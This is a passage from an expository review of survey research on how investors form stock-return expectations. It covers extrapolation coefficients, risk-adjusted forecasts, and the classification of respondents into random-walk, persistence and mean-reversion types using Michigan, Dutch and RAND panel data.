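These results establish the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. Gallup's numbers are differences between percentages of people, and Greenwood and Shleifer converted them into returns using data from 1998 to 2003, when Gallup also asked people to forecast a percentage return. On that scale, a 20% rise in the market raised the average forecast by about 1.8 points, so b was about 0.09. For finance chiefs, the simple regression gives a b of about 0.03, and the fading-weights version gives a similar value, 0.035. Its c was 0.147, and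 an extra point of return over a year is about a quarter of a point in each of four quarters, which together carry 96% of the weight, so b is 0.147 × 0.25 × 0.96.

Both numbers are far below 1, the value for the persistence type. They are also within the range of yearly autocorrelations consistent with 126 years of American returns, roughly -0.17 to 0.17. So a group isn't making an obvious mistake just by raising its forecast by a point or two after a very good year.

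Vissing-Jorgensen (2004), in *Perspectives on Behavioral Finance*, had earlier found much bigger movements in Gallup's percentage answers, using interviews with about 1,000 investors a month. The average forecast for the next year was 11.8% in 1998, 15.8% in January 2000, near the peak of the market, and about 6% at the end of 2002. From the peak to the end of 2002, the forecast fell by roughly 10 points, while the S&P 500's yearly return fell by 43, from about 21% in 1999 to about -22% in 2002. This gives a b of about 0.23. The estimate uses only two dates, one near the top of a boom and one after a crash, and a few very high answers can pull up an average, but it shows how much b depends on the period and the measure. Forecasts for the next ten years moved much less.

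Investors with at least $100,000 in financial assets gave forecasts about a percentage point lower than other investors, but their forecasts rose and fell in the same way, so the pattern wasn't confined to people with little at stake. It also didn't depend on thinking shares were good value. In the last two years of the boom, about half of investors thought the market was overvalued, but only about a quarter of those expected it to fall.

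Greenwood and Shleifer also checked whether people were reacting to the economy. They found that earnings growth, unemployment and interest rates explained little once the regression included past returns and the price level. Frydman and Stillwagon extended the same survey measures to 2015 and, using a different econometric method, found that economic fundamentals played a major role and extrapolation only a transient one. The disagreement is hard to settle because share prices respond to the same economic news that people read, so a regression has trouble separating the effect of past returns from the effect of the news.

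### Survey forecasts and model-based expected returns

Economists also estimate expected returns from market and spending data instead of surveys. Returns have tended to be low after periods when shares were expensive relative to dividends, so a low dividend-price ratio implies a low expected return. Other estimates use consumer spending, since many models assume that people accept lower returns on shares when they feel well off. If the average investor held the beliefs these models assume, the correlation between the survey forecasts and the model-based ones would be 1, apart from measurement noise.

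In all six surveys, the correlation with the dividend-price ratio was negative, as the table shows, so investors tended to expect higher returns when the ratio implied lower ones. Greenwood and Shleifer found similar negative correlations with an estimate of expected returns that rises as consumption falls toward its habitual level, except among the newsletters, where the link was negligible. The results for the ratio of consumption to wealth were mixed, with a positive correlation of 0.37 in Shiller's survey. Higher survey forecasts also tended to precede lower returns, though the link over one year was weak.

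The finding about dividends partly follows from the finding about past returns. A rise in share prices automatically lowers the dividend-price ratio, so forecasts that follow the market tend to be high when the ratio is low. The comparison is still useful because past returns alone can't show whether a small positive b is wrong, whereas the valuation measures imply that forecasts should usually fall after a long boom.

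### The objection that people adjust for risk

One defense of the view that investors are rational is that people answer a different question from the one in the survey. The economist John Cochrane suggested that respondents may report risk-neutral expectations, which give more weight to outcomes in which money would be more valuable to them.

Suppose a share fund is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 10%, and a government bond pays 4%. The expected return on the fund is 10%. A cautious person gives the loss extra weight, because it would come when they are poorer. If they put 35% on the gain and 65% on the loss, the risk-weighted return is 0.35 × 30 - 0.65 × 10, or 4%. This equals the bond's return because someone who can trade freely will keep buying shares until another purchase is no longer worth the risk, and at that point the risk-weighted return on shares matches the safe rate. The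 theory that survey respondents report risk-weighted returns therefore predicts that all of them will give the safe interest rate as their forecast, whatever they believe about shares.

Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2020), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments*, tested this prediction by subtracting the yield on US government debt of the same maturity from each survey's average or median forecast. For one-year forecasts, the average gap was 3.9 percentage points for chief financial officers, 6.6 for Gallup's investors, and 5.0 for the wealthy individuals and 5.2 for the professional investors in Shiller's surveys. These gaps are all far too large to be due to chance.

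Some households can't borrow at the government's rate, so a higher interest rate might be the right comparison for them. Replacing government yields with one-year mortgage rates still left gaps of about one to five percentage points, and wealthy investors, who can borrow easily, gave much the same answers as everyone else.

If people reported the safe rate, any gap between their answers and that rate would be measurement error and wouldn't move with the market. Adam and colleagues rejected the combined prediction of no gap and no movement for 23 of their 28 series. For individual investors and finance chiefs, the gap either widened when shares were expensive or showed no clear pattern, while for Shiller's professionals it mostly narrowed. The link with share prices was weaker than in Greenwood and Shleifer's data because interest rates and share prices tended to be high at the same time.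 So some of the optimism at high prices came from people adding a similar margin to a higher interest rate.

A milder version of the objection is that people shade their forecasts down without going all the way to the safe rate. Adam and colleagues compared forecasts with predictions based on the price-dividend ratio, using data back to 1926. In their longest series, which extends the Gallup survey with other sources, forecasts were on average 2.1 points too high, with a standard error of about 2 points. This estimate is too imprecise to show that forecasts are unbiased, but it makes downward shading of more than about 2 points unlikely. Investors were also too optimistic in the late 1990s and too pessimistic in early 2009, after the crash. Extrapolation can produce that change in the direction of the error, but constant downward shading can't.

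### Forecasts that stay near the long-run average

Delikouras (2023), in *What to Expect when Expecting Returns*, reads similar data in nearly the opposite way. He compared average forecasts with the average return over a much longer period than the survey covered. Between 2000 and 2003, Gallup's investors expected about 1.2 points more than the S&P 500's average return of 7.6% since 1928, a difference chance could easily explain. Their forecasts missed actual returns in those years by 17 points. The finance chiefs' forecasts from 2004 to 2018 were also statistically indistinguishable from the long-run average. Delikouras concludes that investors forecast the long-run average and hardly adjust their forecasts when conditions change, much as the random-walk type does.

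The match with the long-run average is less certain than it sounds. The standard error of the Gallup comparison is about 1.6 points, so investors' expectations could have been 4 points too high without the test detecting it. Delikouras also left dividends out of the benchmark returns. Finance chiefs expected 5.7% on average in Adam and colleagues' data, so including dividends would make their forecasts look clearly pessimistic compared with past returns.

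Delikouras's claim that forecasts barely move fits Greenwood and Shleifer's results for finance chiefs. The chiefs' average forecast had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 17 points for yearly market returns. With a b of 0.03, even a 40-point change in the market's return moves the forecast by only 1.2 points. The claim fits Gallup's investors less well. Delikouras puts their forecast in 2000 at 12.5%, significantly above the long-run average, and Vissing-Jorgensen's series had fallen to about half that by the end of 2002. A study that reports only whether b differs from zero will classify such a group as extrapolators, while one that looks at the level of forecasts may classify it as rational on average. Reporting both the size of b and the range of the forecasts avoids this confusion.

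### Extrapolation changes over time

A single regression over several decades assumes that people always weight past returns in the same way. Cassella and Gulen (2018), in *Extrapolation bias and the predictability of stock returns by price-scaled variables*, instead re-estimated the weights as new survey data arrived. Their measure, the degree of extrapolative weighting, is high when people rely on recent returns much more than on distant ones, and it varied considerably over time. High share prices relative to measures such as dividends were followed by low returns only when this measure was high. A plausible reason is that people who rely mostly on recent returns lose their optimism soon after prices stop rising, so an overpriced market corrects quickly, while people who give more weight to distant returns stay optimistic for longer.

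He, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Time Variation in Extrapolation and Anomalies*, used the same measure to predict returns on strategies that buy out-of-favour stocks and sell popular ones. These strategies earned about 0.86% a month after periods of high extrapolative weighting. Two research teams have made useful predictions with the measure, which suggests that its movements are more than noise.

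The estimate of c is much less stable. In the internet appendix to that paper, it ranged from 6.5 to 222.8 for two investor surveys between 1992 and 2018, with a median of 24.5. Much of this variation probably comes from the formula. When λ is close to 1, the weighted average covers many years and hardly moves, so c has to be very large to reproduce the same swings in forecasts. A researcher comparing two periods should first convert c and λ into b, as in the calculation for finance chiefs.

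### What an average can't reveal

Everything so far concerns the average person in a survey, who may not resemble anyone in it. Suppose each person forecasts

m + b_i × (x - m)

where m is the long-run mean, x is last year's return and b_i is that person's own extrapolation coefficient. Averaging over everyone gives the same formula with the average of all the b_i in place of b_i. The group's coefficient is therefore just the average of its members' coefficients, and very different groups can share one. All four groups below have a coefficient of 0.1, with m at 9.5%.

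| Members of the group | Average forecast after +20% | Average forecast after -20% | Standard deviation of forecasts after +20% | Standard deviation of forecasts after -20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone extrapolates slightly (b = 0.1) | 10.55% | 6.55% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% random-walk, 10% persistence | 10.55% | 6.55% | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 40% persistence, 30% random-walk, 30% mean-reversion | 10.55% | 6.55% | 8.7 points | 24.5 points |
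| 55% persistence, 45% mean-reversion | 10.55% | 6.55% | 10.4 points | 29.4 points |

Regressing the average forecast on past returns cannot distinguish these groups, however many rounds the survey has. In the second group, nine people in ten ignore past returns. In the last group, everyone uses them, but strong beliefs in persistence and in mean-reversion nearly cancel. Even a coefficient of zero could come from a group split evenly between persistence and mean-reversion types.

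The same problem affects changes over time. A rising coefficient may mean that everyone has started to extrapolate more, that some random-walk types have become persistence types, or only that the survey reached different people, as Gallup did by interviewing a new sample every month. Fading rates have a similar problem. If half the group remembers only last year and half remembers a decade, the estimated λ will describe neither half.

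A group's average coefficient can be positive even if only some of its members extrapolate, which also matters for theories of the market. In *X-CAPM*, Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) modelled a market in which some investors extrapolate past price changes and the others are fully rational. The model could reproduce many features of actual prices while remaining consistent with the surveys.

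The spread of answers gives some of the missing information. If people belong to pure types, they should agree after an ordinary year and disagree more the further last year's return was from the mean. Vissing-Jorgensen found that the standard deviation of one-year forecasts across investors averaged 10.3 points, and 9.2 points among those with at least $100,000. With that much disagreement, the investors can't all have been identical, slight extrapolators. But disagreement peaked just before the market began to fall, whereas pure types would have disagreed most after the heavy losses of 2002, which were much further from the long-run mean than the gains of 1999. People also differ in what they think the long-run mean is, and some are guessing, so the spread alone can't give the share of each type.

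Part of the disagreement came from investors' own returns. Those whose portfolios had gained more than 20% in the past year expected about 10 percentage points more from the market than those who had gained up to 10%. With age and investing experience held constant, each extra point of return on a person's own portfolio was associated with an expected market return 0.42 points higher in late 1999, but only about 0.1 points higher for most of 2001. People who exaggerate their past gains may also exaggerate their forecasts, which would inflate these figures. Even so, the figures show that investors facing the same market in the same month drew on different past returns. Averaging their forecasts and regressing the average on a single index hides that difference.

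## Sorting people by comparison with three ideal forecasters

One way to find out which expectation types make up a group average is to work out how each type would answer a survey question, then look for people who answer that way. Dominitz and Manski did this twice with the Michigan survey. In their 2005 working paper, at most 14.4% of people who answered the question twice came close to any of the three types. In their 2011 journal article, they used a looser method that assigned everyone a type.

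### What each type would answer

Each type is an ideal forecaster who applies one rule exactly. Respondents to the Michigan question give only the chance of a gain, which depends on the mean return divided by the standard deviation if returns are normally distributed. The answers below assume a 20% return over the past year and the long-run standard deviation of 18% for all three types.

| Type | Mean | Mean / 18 | Chance of a gain | Round answers that count as near |
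|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | 9.5% | 0.528 | 70.1% | 65, 70, 75, 80 |
| Persistence | 20% | 1.111 | 86.7% | 80, 85, 90 |
| Mean-reversion | -1% | -0.056 | 47.8% | 40, 45, 50, 55 |

To see how the last column works, suppose a respondent says 75. Dominitz and Manski allow for rounding by treating this as anything from 72 to 78. None of the three types' chances falls in that range, so the person belongs to no type under an exact test. Dominitz and Manski thought this test too strict and focused on whether a person is near a type, meaning within 5 points of the type's chance. For the random-walk type, that range is 65.1 to 75.1, which overlaps with 72 to 78, so the respondent may be near it. The respondent can't be near the other two types, because the persistence type's range starts at 81.7 and the mean-reversion type's ends at 52.8.

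An answer of 80 is less clear because it could stand for anything from 75 to 85, which just touches the random-walk range and overlaps with the persistence range. Answers of 60, 95 and 100 match none of the three forecasters.

The real tests differ from this example in that the persistence type uses the volatility of the last five years' returns, which was about 20% in the summer of 2002. Using that figure in the example would lower the persistence type's answer from 87% to 84%.

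The types' answers also change as the market moves. Here are their answers for four months of the Michigan survey, next to people's average answer.

| Month | Return over the past year | Random-walk | Persistence | Mean-reversion | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | -24% | 70% | 8% | 99% | 41% |
| August 2003 | 10% | 70% | 65% | 69% | 41% |
| October 2003 | 19% | 70% | 81% | 51% | 48% |
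| February 2004 | 36% | 70% | 94% | 17% | 53% |

In August 2003, the past year's return was almost exactly the long-run average, so all three types gave much the same answer and researchers couldn't tell them apart. The same was true in July 2003 and August 2004. Researchers planning a similar study should survey people after a very good or very bad year, and preferably after both.

### Why the method gives only upper bounds

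A person who answers 20% in February 2003 is not near the persistence type, whose forecast that month was 8%, and is even further from the other two. The test can rule out a type but can't confirm one, because people can arrive at the same number in many ways. Someone might say 70% because they looked up how often the market has risen, because they feel fairly optimistic, or because they gave the same answer to the previous question.

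Answers of 50% can produce misleading matches. The mean-reversion type would have given a 51% chance of a gain in October 2003 and a 46% chance in April 2004. Anyone interviewed in those two months who said "fifty-fifty" both times for lack of any view would therefore match the mean-reversion type both times. In most other months, the same two answers would match none of the three types.

The share of people who pass is therefore the largest share that could belong to a type. The smallest possible share is zero, since every match could be a coincidence. Dominitz and Manski accept this range because they don't want to assume that they know every type in the population. Other researchers do make that assumption, including El-Gamal and Grether, who estimated in 1995 how common different rules for updating beliefs were among the participants in an experiment. Assuming that everyone belongs to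 one of a few listed types lets researchers estimate the actual shares, but the estimates depend on the list being right.

A person whose answer matches two types counts towards the upper bound for each, so the upper bound for all three types together can be smaller than the sum of the separate bounds.

### The bounds in the 2005 working paper

All of the figures in this table come from the 2005 working paper and use the 5-point tolerance. They are the largest possible shares.

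| Who answered what | Random-walk | Persistence | Mean-reversion | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, one answer (4,842 people) | 18.0% | 19.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% |
| Michigan, two answers six months apart (3,885 people) | 7.6% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 14.4% |
| SEE, four answers in one interview (1,189 people) | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

(The first row follows the paper's text. Its table of results has slightly different numbers for the same people, with 43.9% for all three types together.)

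Dominitz and Manski point out that readers with different views could each find support in the first row. Someone who believes in persistence can say that up to a fifth of the public thinks that way. Someone who wants a simple model can say that three types might account for close to half of all answers, and a sceptic can reply that they leave out more than half.

The sceptic has the better case, because 43% is about what coincidence would produce. The working paper reports how often Michigan respondents gave each number, so we can calculate how many answers would match a type in any given month if people ignored past returns. After a 20% year, as in the example above, about half would match. The average over the survey's 27 months is about 45%, slightly more than the share that actually matched. One answer per person can't provide evidence for the types, because their ranges cover so much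 of the scale, including popular answers such as 70, 75 and 80.

Two answers from each person make a much better test than one. The random-walk type's answer never changes, so anyone who answers between 65 and 80 in both interviews passes. About 20% of all answers are in that range, so about 4% of people would pass if each person's two answers were unrelated, but 7.6% did. Some people therefore kept a view close to the random-walk type's, although the test can't show whether they reached it by thinking about long-run returns. The persistence type's answer changed a great deal, for instance from 14% in December 2002 to 46% in June 2003, and at most 4.5% of people stayed close to it in both interviews.

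The two groups in the Michigan rows contain different people, because those with one answer include some who refused a second interview and some whom the survey reached only once during the period. The drop from 43.4% to 14.4% is therefore not entirely due to the harder test. Without the tolerance of 5 points on either side, the bound for all three types falls to 21.3% for people with one answer and 2.6% for people with two.

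The SEE result is weak evidence about how people use past returns, although it looks the most damaging. For example, a respondent might give the chances that a $1,000 investment will end the year above $1,000, $1,100, $1,200 and $1,500. Suppose their beliefs about the return have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 39%, the medians Dominitz and Manski found in that survey.

| Chance of ending above | Random-walk type | This respondent | Near? |
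|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| $1,100 | 49% | 60% | No |
| $1,200 | 28% | 50% | No |
| $1,500 | 1% | 22% | No |

The respondent matches the random-walk type exactly on the chance of a gain but not on the other three questions, because they think large gains are much more likely than they have been historically. They might still believe that last year's return doesn't help predict next year's. The four-question test rejects people who misjudge volatility or the long-run average, as well as those who extrapolate.

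### The direction of change in the 2011 article

The journal version, *Measuring and interpreting expectations of equity returns* (Dominitz and Manski, 2011), no longer requires people to give the right number. It sorts people interviewed twice only by whether their answer moved in the same direction as the market's return over the past year. If that return has risen since the first interview, a persistence type's answer should rise, a mean-reversion type's should fall, and a random-walk type's should stay the same.

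Someone who answered 40 in February 2003 and 50 in August 2003 is a persistence type under the 2011 method, because the answer rose as the past-year return went from -24% to 10%. The 2005 method excludes this person after the first interview, because 40 is far from the three ideal forecasters' answers of 8, 70 and 99.

Manski (2015), summarizing this work in *Survey Measurement of Heterogeneous Probabilistic Expectations*, reports that the 2011 shares were 27% random-walk, 41% persistence and 32% mean-reversion. He calls the analysis exploratory and concludes that expectations are very heterogeneous, with persistence the most common type but covering less than half of respondents. In the working paper, only 18% of people repeated their first answer exactly, so the 27% probably includes some people whose answers changed slightly.

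The direction test assigns a type to every possible pair of answers, so these three shares would add up to 100% even if nobody in America had ever thought about past returns. The total is therefore not evidence that the public divides into these three types. The 2005 bounds come from a different test applied to the same survey, which is why one paper reports "41% persistence" and another "at most 4.5%".

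### What random answers do to both methods

In the RAND panel, von Gaudecker and Wogrolly found that a typical member's answers on the chance of a gain had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across rounds, nearly as large as the 17.8 points by which members' average answers differed from each other. Part of the movement in a person's answers reflects news and real changes of mind, but some of it must be noise, because people don't give the same answer every time even when they haven't changed their minds.

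Suppose 900 people are all random-walk types who believe the chance of a gain is 70%. They are a little careless, so in each of two interviews a third say 60%, a third say 70% and a third say 80%, with no connection between a person's two answers. Of the nine equally likely pairs of answers, the answer stays the same in three, rises in three and falls in three. If the market's return has gone up between the interviews, the direction method classifies 300 people as random-walk types, 300 as persistence types and 300 as mean-reversion types.

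The 2005 method also gives the wrong result for these people. An answer of 60 falls just outside the random-walk type's tolerance and 80 falls just inside it, so two thirds pass the first interview and four ninths, or 400 people, pass both. The method therefore puts the share of random-walk types at 44% at most, although everyone in the group is one. The upper bounds hold only if people report what they believe, apart from rounding. If they don't, each further question makes the error larger.

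In a fairer benchmark for the 2011 shares, the 27% of people who didn't change their answers stay the same and the rest move up or down at random.

| | Random-walk | Persistence | Mean-reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 article | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| 27% steady, everyone else random | 27% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| All random-walk types, careless answers | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The shares in the first two rows are close. Among people whose answers moved, 56% moved with the market's return and 44% moved against it. If the article used about as many people as the working paper, roughly 2,800 of them changed their answers, and that many coin flips would almost never split so unevenly. So the lean towards persistence is real but small. If 27% of people gave steady answers, 64% answered at random and 9% were true persistence types, the shares would exactly match those of 2011 with no mean-reversion types.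 A population in which nearly everyone extrapolates slightly and answers carelessly would produce roughly the same shares.

Even the lean might not be a response to returns. For people first interviewed in 15 of the 21 possible months, the past-year return had risen by their second interview, as the market recovered from its low. Anything else that made Americans more optimistic over the same period would have pushed answers in the same direction. The 2005 working paper groups the paired answers into eleven bands, and 42% of people moved to a higher band between interviews, 34% moved to a lower one and 24% stayed in the same one. Labelling people only by whether they had grown more optimistic, without using any stock market data, would have produced shares very close to the published ones.

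This criticism applies to the shares and leaves open whether the types exist. If both of each person's answers were drawn at random from everyone's answers, only about 12% of people would have stayed in the same band, but twice as many did. Something about each person persists, though it may be a general level of optimism that has little to do with trends.

### Types that are too narrow, or too few

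The 2005 abstract concludes that the three types "do not adequately explain the diverse expectations held by the population". The 2011 abstract omits this conclusion and says only that the data help show how common several types are. The survey had not changed in between, and it is still unclear why the strict test failed.

The sorting may have failed because the definitions are too narrow. Between February 2003 and February 2004, the persistence type's estimated chance of a gain rose 86 points, from 8% to 94%, while the average respondent's rose 12 points, from 41% to 53%. Someone whose estimate rises 12 points when the market goes from a terrible year to an excellent one is extrapolating in any ordinary sense, but the strict test excludes them. The definitions also fix things that have nothing to do with trends, such as the long-run average, the volatility and the one-year period people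 look back over. Dominitz and Manski accept that other definitions might do better.

Each type added to the list would account for a few more respondents, but they doubt that any short list could cover the variety of answers. They point out that answers vary no less among people who ought to know more. The standard deviation was 29.2 points among people with a bachelor's degree and 28.6 among people with no education beyond high school. They also mention people who use economic and political news instead of past returns.

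The spread of answers is weaker evidence for this second view than it seems. The types are meant to capture how a forecast changes when returns change, so two persistence types can still give answers 40 points apart if one thinks shares are generally a good investment and the other thinks they are a gamble. A better test would estimate each person's usual answer and sensitivity to past returns, then check whether the sensitivities cluster around a few values.

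The Michigan data can't support that test. The model has two unknowns for each person, a usual level and a sensitivity, and the survey has only two answers from each person, so the model fits any pair of answers perfectly. Each person would need at least three interviews before their answers could contradict the model, and many more if the answers are as noisy as the RAND panel's.

Dominitz and Manski proposed including the several thresholds of their SEE questions in a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly, and holding long interviews with small groups to learn what they know about past returns. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly had repeated answers from the same people. They compared each person with the three types by calculating the fraction of that person's answers that were within 10 points of the answer that type would give, so one careless answer no longer disqualified anyone.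 They did this once with the types fully specified, as in 2005, and once with types defined only by how they respond to returns. For their main results, they used a statistical procedure to find groups in the data instead of using the ideal forecasters.

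## Sorting people with statistical models

The tests in the previous section cannot handle careless answers well. A statistical model can allow for some carelessness and estimate which response to past returns best explains all of a person's answers over several years. Heiss and colleagues built such a model for 5,718 members of a Dutch internet panel, who answered percent-chance questions in eight waves between 2004 and 2016.

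### A hidden type for each person

Their model is a finite mixture. It assumes that the population contains three types, that each type has its own extrapolation coefficient b, and that researchers can't observe anyone's type directly. In simplified form, each person forecasts

forecast = usual level + b × (last year's return - m) + noise

The usual level is what the person would forecast after an average year, and it differs between people. The noise covers passing moods and careless answers.

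The full model is more complicated because people state percentages instead of forecasts, and they round them. It assumes that how coarsely someone rounds is a lasting habit. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly find this hard to reconcile with the fact that people round less near 0 and 100.

To estimate a mixture, a researcher starts with a guess at the three coefficients and the share of each type. For each person, the software calculates how likely their answers would be for each type, multiplies each likelihood by that type's share, and adds the three products. It then adjusts the coefficients and shares until the whole sample's answers are as likely as possible. The results for the Dutch panel are below, with forecasts for someone whose usual level is 9.5%.

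| Type | b | Share | Forecast after +20% | Forecast after -20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | 0.03 | 60% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| Mean-reversion | -0.58 | 19% | 3.4% | 26.6% |
| Persistence | 0.66 | 21% | 16.4% | -10.0% |

The persistence and mean-reversion types are milder than Dominitz and Manski's ideal forecasters, whose coefficients are 1 and -1, but they still react several times more strongly than historical stock returns justify. Because their reactions nearly cancel, the average b, weighted by each type's share, is about 0.05, between 0.03 for the finance chiefs and 0.09 for Gallup's investors. Someone who looked only at the average forecast would conclude that the Dutch public extrapolates a little, even though 40% of people in this model react strongly.

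The model gives the probability that each person belongs to each type, rather than assigning them to one. Suppose someone with a usual level of 9.5% forecasts 12% after a year with a 20% return and 5% after a year with a -20% return, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Type | Errors in the two forecasts | Relative likelihood | Likelihood × share | Probability |
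|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | 2.2 and -3.6 | 0.91 | 0.549 | 88% |
| Mean-reversion | 8.6 and -21.6 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 2% |
| Persistence | -4.4 and 15.0 | 0.30 | 0.062 | 10% |

The relative likelihood is e^(-S/200), where S is the sum of the two squared errors and 200 is twice the noise variance. This person's forecast fell when the market's return fell, so the direction-of-change method would classify them as a persistence type. Under the mixture model, the probability that they are one is only 10%, because a persistence type should have changed their forecast by 26 points and this person changed theirs by 7.

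### Why the direction of change gives different shares

The direction-of-change method classifies about 30% of people in the same Dutch data as random-walk types, 26% as mean-reversion types and 44% as persistence types. Much of the gap comes from people like the one above, who hardly react to returns but rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

Noise doesn't explain all of it. Suppose the mixture shares are right, half of the random-walk types repeat their answer, the other half move up or down at random, and everyone else moves in the direction their type implies. The method would then find 30% random-walk, 34% mean-reversion and 36% persistence types. The persistence share it found is 8 points higher, so something else must have moved answers in the same direction as the market. Economic news is an obvious candidate, since share prices and people's general confidence both respond to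 it.

### Pessimists and people who ignore the market

In any one wave, everyone faces nearly the same past return, so the model can't separate a person's usual level from their reaction to that return. Suppose the market has just gained 20% and someone forecasts 3.4%. They could be a mean-reversion type whose usual level is 9.5%, or a pessimist with a b of 0.03 who would forecast about 3% in any year.

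| | Usual level | b | Forecast after +20% | Forecast after -20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reversion type | 9.5% | -0.58 | 3.4% | 26.6% |
| Pessimist | 3.1% | 0.03 | 3.4% | 2.2% |

A low forecast after a good year could come from a pessimist or from someone who expects mean-reversion, and a second interview after a bad year would show which. Without one, the classification depends on the model's assumption about how optimism is spread across the population. A model that assumes a bell curve, for example, will classify an unusually large number of low forecasts after a good year as coming from mean-reversion types, when the public may simply contain many pessimists. Over twelve years people join and leave a panel, so some will have given too few answers to be classified from those alone.

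The coefficients also depend on very few market outcomes, because eight survey waves contain only about eight past returns, however many thousands of people answer. If Dutch households were gloomy in one wave for reasons unrelated to the stock market, a model that uses only returns will attribute part of their gloom to the market.

The random-walk share has a different problem, because a b near zero can mean that someone believes past returns are uninformative or that they don't know what past returns were. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly used data on 2,067 members of the RAND panel, who were asked about the Dow's return over the past year when it was between 7% and 16%. Only 42% picked a correct range. Another 31% said they didn't know, 7% named too large a gain, and 20% thought the market had fallen.

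A model could also assign the last group to the wrong type. A persistence type who wrongly thinks the market has fallen will lower their forecast after a good year, and a model that uses the true return will count this as evidence of mean reversion.

The model always finds three types because it assumes three, so there may not be three distinct types. Suppose instead that people's coefficients follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.39, the values implied by the Dutch estimates. The standard three-point approximation of this curve places 17% of people at -0.63, 67% at 0.05 and 17% at 0.73. These numbers are close to the Dutch estimates, so the three types might just be points on a continuous scale from strong contrarians to strong extrapolators.

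### Five groups found in the data

Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly did not choose the types in advance. They used the 3,030 members of the RAND panel who had answered at least five times. These members averaged 26 waves each, which gives far more information about each person than Dominitz and Manski had, but still too little to estimate a separate model for everyone.

Their procedure has two steps. They first described each person with fourteen numbers, calculated from the panel's three percent-chance questions:

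- the average and the standard deviation of each answer over time (six numbers)
- how each answer moved with the Dow's return over the previous month (three) and with the tone of economic news (three)
- how often the person's answers fitted together, and how often they meant their answer as a probability and not as "don't know" (two)

Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly included news because members of the panel seemed to pay more attention to the economy than to share prices. When a separate survey asked 114 members what they had thought about most while answering, the state of the economy was by far the most common reply. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly measured the tone of news with a media research firm's ratings of evening news items on CBS, Fox and NBC as positive, neutral or negative.

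An algorithm called k-means then sorted people into groups. After the fourteen numbers are rescaled to have the same spread, it looks for the grouping in which members are as close as possible to their group's average. The common version starts with arbitrary group centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, recalculates the centres, and repeats until nobody changes group.

In the second step, von Gaudecker and Wogrolly estimated how each group's expected return responded to the Dow and to news. The table shows the results from their online appendix, in percentage points. A strong month is one with a return one standard deviation (4.3 points) higher, and good news is news one standard deviation better.

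| Group | Share | Average forecast | Response to a strong month | Response to good news | Total response to seven strong months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | 25% | -5.6% | -0.02 | 0.42 | -0.22 |
| Mean reverters | 19% | 0.3% | -0.53 | -0.47 | -0.69 |
| Extrapolators | 17% | 0.8% | 0.72 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| "Ignorants" | 13% | 2.8% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Sophisticates | 26% | 4.7% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

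The last column adds up the estimated effects of the latest month and the six before it. Mean reverters responded almost entirely to the latest month, while extrapolators responded to the last two. Sophisticates and ignorants reacted weakly to any single month but kept reacting for longer, so over seven months they extrapolated too.

The most optimistic group, the sophisticates, came closest to the Dow's historical return of 7.3%. They knew the most about past returns, financial matters and probability, and 44% of them owned shares outside retirement accounts. Ignorants followed the market least and scored lowest on financial knowledge, and only 15% of them owned shares. Their fairly high average forecast isn't very reliable, because only 14% of their sets of answers were consistent and they often answered 50% to mean they were unsure.

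Extrapolators and mean reverters, however, were much alike in education, income, financial knowledge and other personal characteristics. Group membership explained about 26% of the variation in forecasts, compared with 12% for a long list of personal characteristics. Most of that 26% came from differences in general optimism, and much less came from differences in how people responded to returns.

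Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly point out that their results broadly agree with the Dutch ones. In both studies, about a fifth of people fall into each of the two responsive groups. The pessimists, ignorants and sophisticates together make up 64% of the RAND sample, close to the Dutch random-walk share of 60%.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because groups with matching names behave very differently. One extra point of return spread over a year adds a twelfth of a point to each month, so the RAND extrapolators' total response of 1.23 converts to a b of about 1.23 / 4.3 / 12, or 0.02. For the RAND mean reverters, b is about -0.01. The corresponding Dutch coefficients were 0.66 and -0.58. These conversions are rough, since the RAND model also includes news and stops at seven months, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. With a b of 0.66 and yearly returns that have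 a standard deviation of 18 points, a group's average forecast would have a standard deviation of about 12 points over time. The standard deviation for the RAND extrapolators was 1.8 points.

Part of the difference probably comes from how each study handles the answers. The band method used for the RAND data can't produce a forecast above 31.5% or below -26%, and it keeps most forecasts close to zero. The Dutch model fits a curve that allows much more extreme forecasts. The RAND groups may also contain many people who hardly respond to returns, which would dilute the group's response.

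### How uncertain membership is

Each person goes into exactly one of the five groups, so the shares don't show how many people were hard to place. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly checked this with a test by Dzemski and Okui. For each person, the test rules out a group if any other group's equation predicts that person's forecasts significantly better. The remaining groups form a 90% confidence set, the groups the person could plausibly belong to.

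| Result for the person | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Only the assigned group is plausible | 35% |
| The assigned group and at least one other are plausible | 24% |
| Only groups other than the assigned one are plausible | 30% |
| No group is plausible | 12% |

The test therefore rejected the assigned group for about four people in ten. This is partly because the test measures only how well an equation predicts forecasts, which depends mostly on getting the person's level of optimism right, while k-means gives equal weight to each of the fourteen numbers. Even so, only about a third of people have a clear label, so the labels are a poor basis for claims about individuals.

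The extrapolator group was also sensitive to the choice of sample. When von Gaudecker and Wogrolly lowered the minimum number of answers from five to three, the sample grew by 298 people. At least 97% of pessimists and sophisticates stayed in their groups, but only 65% of extrapolators did. Another 21% of extrapolators moved to the mean reverters, the group meant to be their opposite. The share of extrapolators fell from 17% to 13%. When they instead required at least fifteen answers, all the extrapolators who remained in the sample kept their label.

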